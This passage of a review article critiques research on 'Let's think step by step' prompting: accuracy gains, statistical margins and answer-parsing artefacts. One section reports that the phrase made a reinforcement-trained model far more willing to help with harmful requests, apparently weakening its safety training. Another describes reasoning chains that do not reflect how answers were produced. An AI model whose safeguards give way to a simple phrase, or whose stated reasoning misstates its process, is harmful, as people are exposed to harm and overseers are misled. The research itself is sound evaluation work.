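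PS+ cut the wrong answers in the sample of 100 from 46 to 39, leaving 5 calculation errors and 7 missing steps. The number of misunderstandings stayed at 27. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't fix misunderstandings, and it is hard to see how a plan could help if the model has already misread the problem.

### How large was the margin?

Wang and colleagues describe the improvement over Zero-shot-CoT as consistent and large. On GSM8K it was 2.9 points, or about 38 of 1,319 problems. If the two scores came from separate samples of that size, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be about 3.8 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

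Testing both prompts on the same problems, however, can make the comparison more precise. By the usual test, the gain would be significant if one prompt was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 29 percent of the problems. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the two prompts' results differed. Self-consistency made a far larger difference than the wording did. Voting over ten chains raised Zero-shot-CoT to 70.7 percent on GSM8K and PS+ to 73.7.

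The gains on MultiArith, AddSub, SingleEq and SVAMP are between 5.8 and 8.0 points, too large for sampling error alone to explain. But the appendix lists every wording the team tried on each dataset, and the reported PS+ score is always the best of them, while Zero-shot-CoT had only one wording. The best PS+ wording differs between datasets. On AddSub, asking for "a complete plan" and "correct numerical calculation" gave 87.8 percent, while asking for "a plan" and "correct numeral calculation" gave 92.2, the score in the main results.

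The appendix also allows a fairer comparison, because it reports one PS+ wording on every arithmetic dataset except AQUA-RAT. Across those five datasets, that wording averages 81.9 percent, compared with 82.7 for the best wording on each and 76.7 for "Let's think step by step". Choosing the best wording for each dataset therefore accounts for about one point of the six-point gain, and the longer prompt probably did help text-davinci-003 with arithmetic.

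The results outside arithmetic are harder to defend. On Coin Flip, PS+ scored 99.6 percent and Zero-shot-CoT 96.8. The team tried six wordings on that task, and a general request to devise a complete plan and carry it out scored only 70.6. The best wording was an instruction to ask at every step whether the person flips the coin and which way up it is, a method written specifically for Coin Flip by people who had seen the task. The CommonsenseQA gain, from 65.2 to 71.9 percent, is more impressive because it came from one of the arithmetic wordings, which included an instruction to extract numerals that is irrelevant to a question about where to find a park bench.

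The advantage may not carry over to other models either. *Promptbreeder* (2023), another paper on automated search, reports 60.5 percent for PS+ on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L. Yang and colleagues got 71.8 percent with the same model using "Let's think step by step". The gap is only suggestive, since the two teams may have run the model differently, but it hardly supports a general advantage for PS+.

### Recent tests of wording

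The PS+ instructions seem to make little difference on newer models. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) added them to a plain request to reason step by step, and tested four Qwen3 reasoning models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Neither accuracy nor the length of the reasoning changed noticeably on three sets of maths problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right, which could hide a small effect. Such models write long chains of thought without being told to, so asking for a plan adds less.

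In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether also giving the model a role helps. Their prompts told it, for example, that it was an expert mathematician and should use that expertise to think step by step. They tested 20 non-reasoning models on seven benchmarks and report improvements of up to 44 percentage points.

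That largest gain belongs to Gemma3-12b on AQUA-RAT, which rose from 23.2 to 67.3 percent. Guessing would score 20 percent, barely below the starting score. But the same model, with the same sentence, solved 85.2 percent of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, so it seems unlikely that it was only guessing at algebra. Khan and colleagues used a single call and took the first text that looked like an answer, so their program may often have picked up a stray capital letter from the reasoning. If so, most of the 44-point gain came from a change in how the model laid out its answer.

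On GSM8K, where the answer is a number, adding a role changed scores by between -1.2 and +4.1 points, with a median gain of about half a point. These figures are favourable to roles, because Khan and colleagues show only the best role and the best position in the prompt for each model and benchmark. They did no significance tests. Unsuitable roles generally lowered scores. On AQUA-RAT, GPT-4o-mini fell to 20.1 percent in the role of a poet, but as a politician it got 79.5 percent, two problems more than with its best expert role.

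Answer extraction probably distorts the results for Japanese prompts too. Takayama and Frank (2025), in *Effectiveness of Zero-Shot-CoT in Japanese Prompts*, put "Let's think step by step", or its Japanese equivalent, after multiple-choice questions on subjects from anatomy to law. Average accuracy fell in both languages:

| Model and language | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
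| GPT-3.5, Japanese | 52.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-3.5, English | 60.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Japanese | 66.6 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 68.2 | 25.8 |

Guessing among four options would give 25 percent. Takayama and Frank suggest that GPT-4o-mini already reasons without being asked, which makes the phrase redundant or even disruptive. Redundancy would explain a lack of improvement, but not a drop to the level of guessing. They too took the answer letter from a single output, so stray letters may again have caused the drop. In Khan's tests, the same model scored 79.0 percent on StrategyQA with the same English sentence, slightly more than without it.

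The GPT-3.5 results are more believable. The loss in English was not statistically significant, but the larger loss in Japanese was. On elementary mathematics, though, the phrase helped in both languages, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy by 24.7 points in Japanese and 27.8 in English.

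## Effects on later models and on biased or harmful answers

Kojima's sentence produced large gains on multi-step arithmetic and a loss on CommonsenseQA, and the same split appears across far more tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, in 110 papers. They did not restrict the search to Kojima's sentence. A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8 percent. Sprague and colleagues don't count that as an improvement, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. A fair comparison would let direct answering use as much, for instance by combining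 answers to several prompts.

Some of the biggest gains outside those three categories came from tasks that also involve calculation or logic. One navigation task is nominally about space, but the model has to count steps to solve it. In a set of questions about moral scenarios, the model has to make two separate judgements and combine them to pick an option.

The team also ran 14 models on 20 datasets, with an answer parser adapted to each model and dataset. This makes the results more trustworthy than those of studies that may have counted stray letters as answers. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores on commonsense and reading comprehension questions changed little or not at all. StrategyQA was an exception. 10 of the 14 models improved significantly on it, whereas text-davinci-002 had lost 2 points with Kojima's plain wording.

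Chain-of-thought prompting also improved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, so Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95 percent of the improvement. This is good evidence about where the gain comes from, but it is less useful for deciding in advance when to ask for reasoning, since the sign may appear only after the model has started calculating.

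### Planning and carrying out the plan

Sprague and colleagues then looked at whether the written steps help with planning a solution or with executing it. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20 percent. Planning means turning this into the equation 1.2 × n = 48, and execution means solving it to get n = 40.

The models wrote their plans as Python programs for mathematics and as formal statements for logic. In one condition the model then gave the answer immediately, and in another it worked through the plan in writing. In a third, a Python interpreter or an automated theorem prover solved the plan instead. For many models and datasets, having a plan accounted for less than half of the gain over direct answering, and working through the steps accounted for more. The external solver did best in most settings, even though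 a Python program that failed to run counted as a wrong answer.

This fits the scratch-paper account of why written steps help, but the experiments used few-shot prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about "Let's think step by step". They also don't rule out a benefit from planning, which Plan-and-Solve seemed to show on GSM8K.

Commonsense questions usually can't be handed to a formal system, and writing out steps can make answers less accurate. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work in which a chain of thought substantially lowered accuracy on some tasks, apparently because the model overcomplicated problems it could have solved without one.

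### Models that reason without being asked

Sprague and colleagues noted that by 2024, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out their reasoning by default when given a reasoning problem. Comparing "Let's think step by step" with direct answering on such a model shows how much reasoning helps, but not how much the sentence adds.

*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) separates the two in an experiment with a diffusion language model, which fills in its output over several passes and not necessarily from left to right. One prompt told the model to give only the final answer, with no reasoning. A second specified only how to state the final answer, and a third added "Let's think step by step" to the second. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained reasoning on the first 250 GSM8K questions, and the percentage of correct answers on 247 of them. The last two columns are for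 settings that restricted the order in which the model could fill in tokens.

| Prompt | Output with reasoning | Accuracy, any order | Accuracy, gated order | Accuracy, blocks of 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.0 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| Answer format only | 96.4 | 77.7 | 84.6 | 84.2 |
| Format and the sentence | 100.0 | 72.9 | 87.4 | 85.4 |

The model nearly always reasoned without being asked, and at about the same length (a median of 277 tokens, compared with 284 when "Let's think step by step" was added). Letting it reason raised its score by at least 32 points. Adding the sentence changed the number of correct answers by between −12 and +7, which is weak evidence of any effect given how few questions there were. The drop occurred when the model could fill in tokens in any order, and so could fix its answer before writing the reasoning.

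Worked examples also no longer beat a simple request for step-by-step reasoning on school mathematics, at least with capable models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without worked examples on GSM8K and MATH, using Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and other open-weight models. All the prompts told the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

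On GSM8K, eight worked examples generally did no better than the instruction alone, and often did worse, after the team corrected a scoring error. The scoring program had taken the last number in the output as the answer, ignoring the boxed answer. Examples had seemed to help before the correction mostly because they showed the models where to put the answer. Older or weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, still improved with examples after the correction.

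Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore worked examples. When they replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", Qwen2.5-72B did about as well as before. LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with them, an accuracy of about 86 percent either way, but only 91 of the errors were the same. The examples evidently did affect what that model wrote, even though they didn't make it more accurate. Since every prompt contained the instruction to reason, the study can't show whether that instruction still helps.

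Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of asking models to think step by step in *QuantumBench*, a benchmark of 769 eight-option questions from university courses on quantum science. About three quarters of the questions require algebra, so a chain of thought should help. Zero-shot-CoT improved many of the ten non-reasoning models they tested, but mostly by small amounts, and it made the models write more, which made them cost more to run.

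GPT-4.1 gained the most, with a large increase in cost. Minami and colleagues attribute its gain to its ability to process more than a million tokens. This seems unlikely, since a solution to an undergraduate problem is far shorter than that. They attribute the small gains of older models to a lack of basic ability. Some of the ten models may also have already been writing out steps, because the ordinary prompt contained only the question and the options and did not forbid reasoning.

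Built-in reasoning made a clearer difference on the same questions. Most of the best models were reasoning models, and no model without built-in reasoning scored above 80 percent. Raising the reasoning setting on models that had one consistently improved accuracy, with a substantial gain from minimal to low.

Asking a model that already reasons to reason more has not helped much either. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of a chemistry model at three stages of training, with 5,000 reactions and eight attempts at each. Accuracy was 0.90, 0.26 and 0.42 points lower with a prompt to think more. Only the first difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it came from unparseable answers. Among parseable answers, accuracy at that stage was 1.15 points higher with the prompt. Telling the model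 to commit to an answer or to consider alternatives didn't improve its overall accuracy at any stage. With 40,000 attempts per condition, the test was large enough to detect a gain of even a couple of points.

### What developers recommend

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises developers not to ask reasoning models to "think step by step", because the models already do so internally and such instructions can sometimes hinder them. The guide gives no measurements to support this, and its examples are o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

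The developers of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, two open-weight reasoning models, recommended nearly the opposite for mathematics. According to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), their guidelines say to ask the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because half of that request concerns the format of the answer, and Cheng's results show how much a format mismatch can distort a score.

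Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, describes asking for step-by-step reasoning as a fallback for when a model's built-in thinking is off. Developers can't turn off built-in thinking on several models, including Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The guide recommends a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" over a detailed procedure written by a person, which is a reason to be wary of prompts as specific as the Coin Flip version of PS+.

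Kojima's experiment can no longer be run in its original form on these models. Kojima's team put the sentence at the beginning of the reply, and since the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's programming interface has rejected requests that supply that beginning. A user can still put the sentence in the question. The direct-answering baseline is also a problem, because in Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. Some Claude models may also decline a request to write their reasoning in the reply.

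Developers now control how much a model reasons mainly through a setting, which Anthropic calls effort. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes a similar setting called the thinking level, which is high by default on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For prompt wording, Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends starting with general instructions and a simple request.

### Stereotypes and harmful questions

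In late 2022, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues tested how the sentence affects answers about people and harmful acts in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* They used the existing stereotype benchmarks CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ. For each question, the model chose among two options that differed in the social group they mentioned and a third saying the answer was unknown. The third was always correct because the questions didn't contain enough information to decide.

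They also had text-davinci-002 generate 200 questions asking for help with harmful behaviour. They then read the models' responses and labelled each as encouraging or discouraging the harm.

Across three OpenAI models, the sentence lowered the share of unbiased choices by an average of 8.8 points and the share of responses that discouraged harm by 19.4. The models differed so much that these averages describe none of them well:

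| Model | Discouraged harm, without the sentence (%) | Discouraged harm, with it (%) | Average change in unbiased choices (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 19 | 18 | −11 |
| text-davinci-002 | 19 | 15 | −17.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 78 | 25 | +2 |

Nearly all of the average effect on harmful questions comes from text-davinci-003. The two earlier models discouraged harm so rarely that their rates could not fall much. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from the same underlying model as text-davinci-002 but trained it with reinforcement learning, and it discouraged harm 59 percentage points more often. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered its rate by 53 points.

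Shaikh and colleagues suggest that prompting a model to "think" lets it get around its safety training. But "Let's think step by step" also gives the answer a cooperative opening, which a list of steps follows more naturally than a refusal does. The team didn't test an equally cooperative opening that didn't ask for reasoning, which they would have needed to do to tell these explanations apart. They noticed that phrases such as "think fast" seemed to produce less toxic answers, but they didn't measure this.

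The stereotype results also depended on the prompt's layout. On CrowS-Pairs, text-davinci-001 chose the unbiased option 21 percent of the time with one layout and 52 percent with another. Adding "Let's think step by step" changed these figures to 24 and 23 percent, an apparent gain of 3 points with the first layout and a loss of 29 with the second. The results for text-davinci-002 are more convincing because its CrowS-Pairs score fell by about 24 points with both layouts. Its scores also fell by an average of 22 points on StereoSet and 6 on BBQ. Some of this loss could still come from the scoring, which counted any output without a recognisable "unknown" choice as a failure, even if the reasoning never reached a clear answer.

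Better instruction following seems to have reduced the problem on stereotype benchmarks, though not reliably. Adding "Let's think step by step" still lowered text-davinci-003's score in two of the six combinations of benchmark and layout. Larger models did worse in some comparisons. Across three sizes of OpenAI's 001 models, the loss on CrowS-Pairs grew with size from 6 to 14 to 29 points. However, the team compared the three sizes using only one layout, and the largest model gained 4 points in another. On Google's openly available Flan models, the sentence raised the share of unbiased choices by an average of 13 points for the smallest version and lowered it by about 5 for the larger ones.

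Shaikh and colleagues also added an instruction to treat groups equally and to choose the unknown option when there wasn't enough information. With this instruction and no request to reason, both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were right at least 96 percent of the time. Adding "Let's think step by step" still lowered accuracy by an average of 11.8 points for text-davinci-002, but by only about 1 point for text-davinci-003. This shows that the newer model could keep following an instruction while it reasoned. The result is weaker evidence of reduced bias, because the instruction practically tells the model which option to choose.

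All these rates come from models that OpenAI had not trained to reason at length before answering, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current reasoning models would give a biased or harmful answer.

### Whether the reasoning shows what produced the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer. Shaikh and colleagues read stereotype answers that had become biased after the sentence was added. In 55 percent of them, the route to the answer was implicit or unclear, with the model stating some facts and then jumping to a choice. Later researchers tested faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt, such as that an expert thinks the answer is B. They counted a response as faithful if it followed the hint and the chain mentioned it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a stricter test, which estimates how much each written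 step changes where the response is heading. Without a hint, a typical chain had at least one step that made a lasting difference. With a hint, most chains had none, and even the steps that mentioned the hint made no lasting difference. A chain can therefore acknowledge the hint and still have played little part in producing the answer. This is compatible with Kudo's finding that models work out arithmetic answers while writing the chain, because those problems came without an answer to copy.

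Reasoning can also look better without leading to better answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test in which nine models planned experiments to identify an unknown mechanism. Explicit instructions to reason in four steps raised all nine models' scores for their written predictions. The instructions had a smaller and mixed effect on how well the proposed experiments could distinguish between the possible mechanisms, and the data were too imprecise to show whether the models identified the right mechanism more often.
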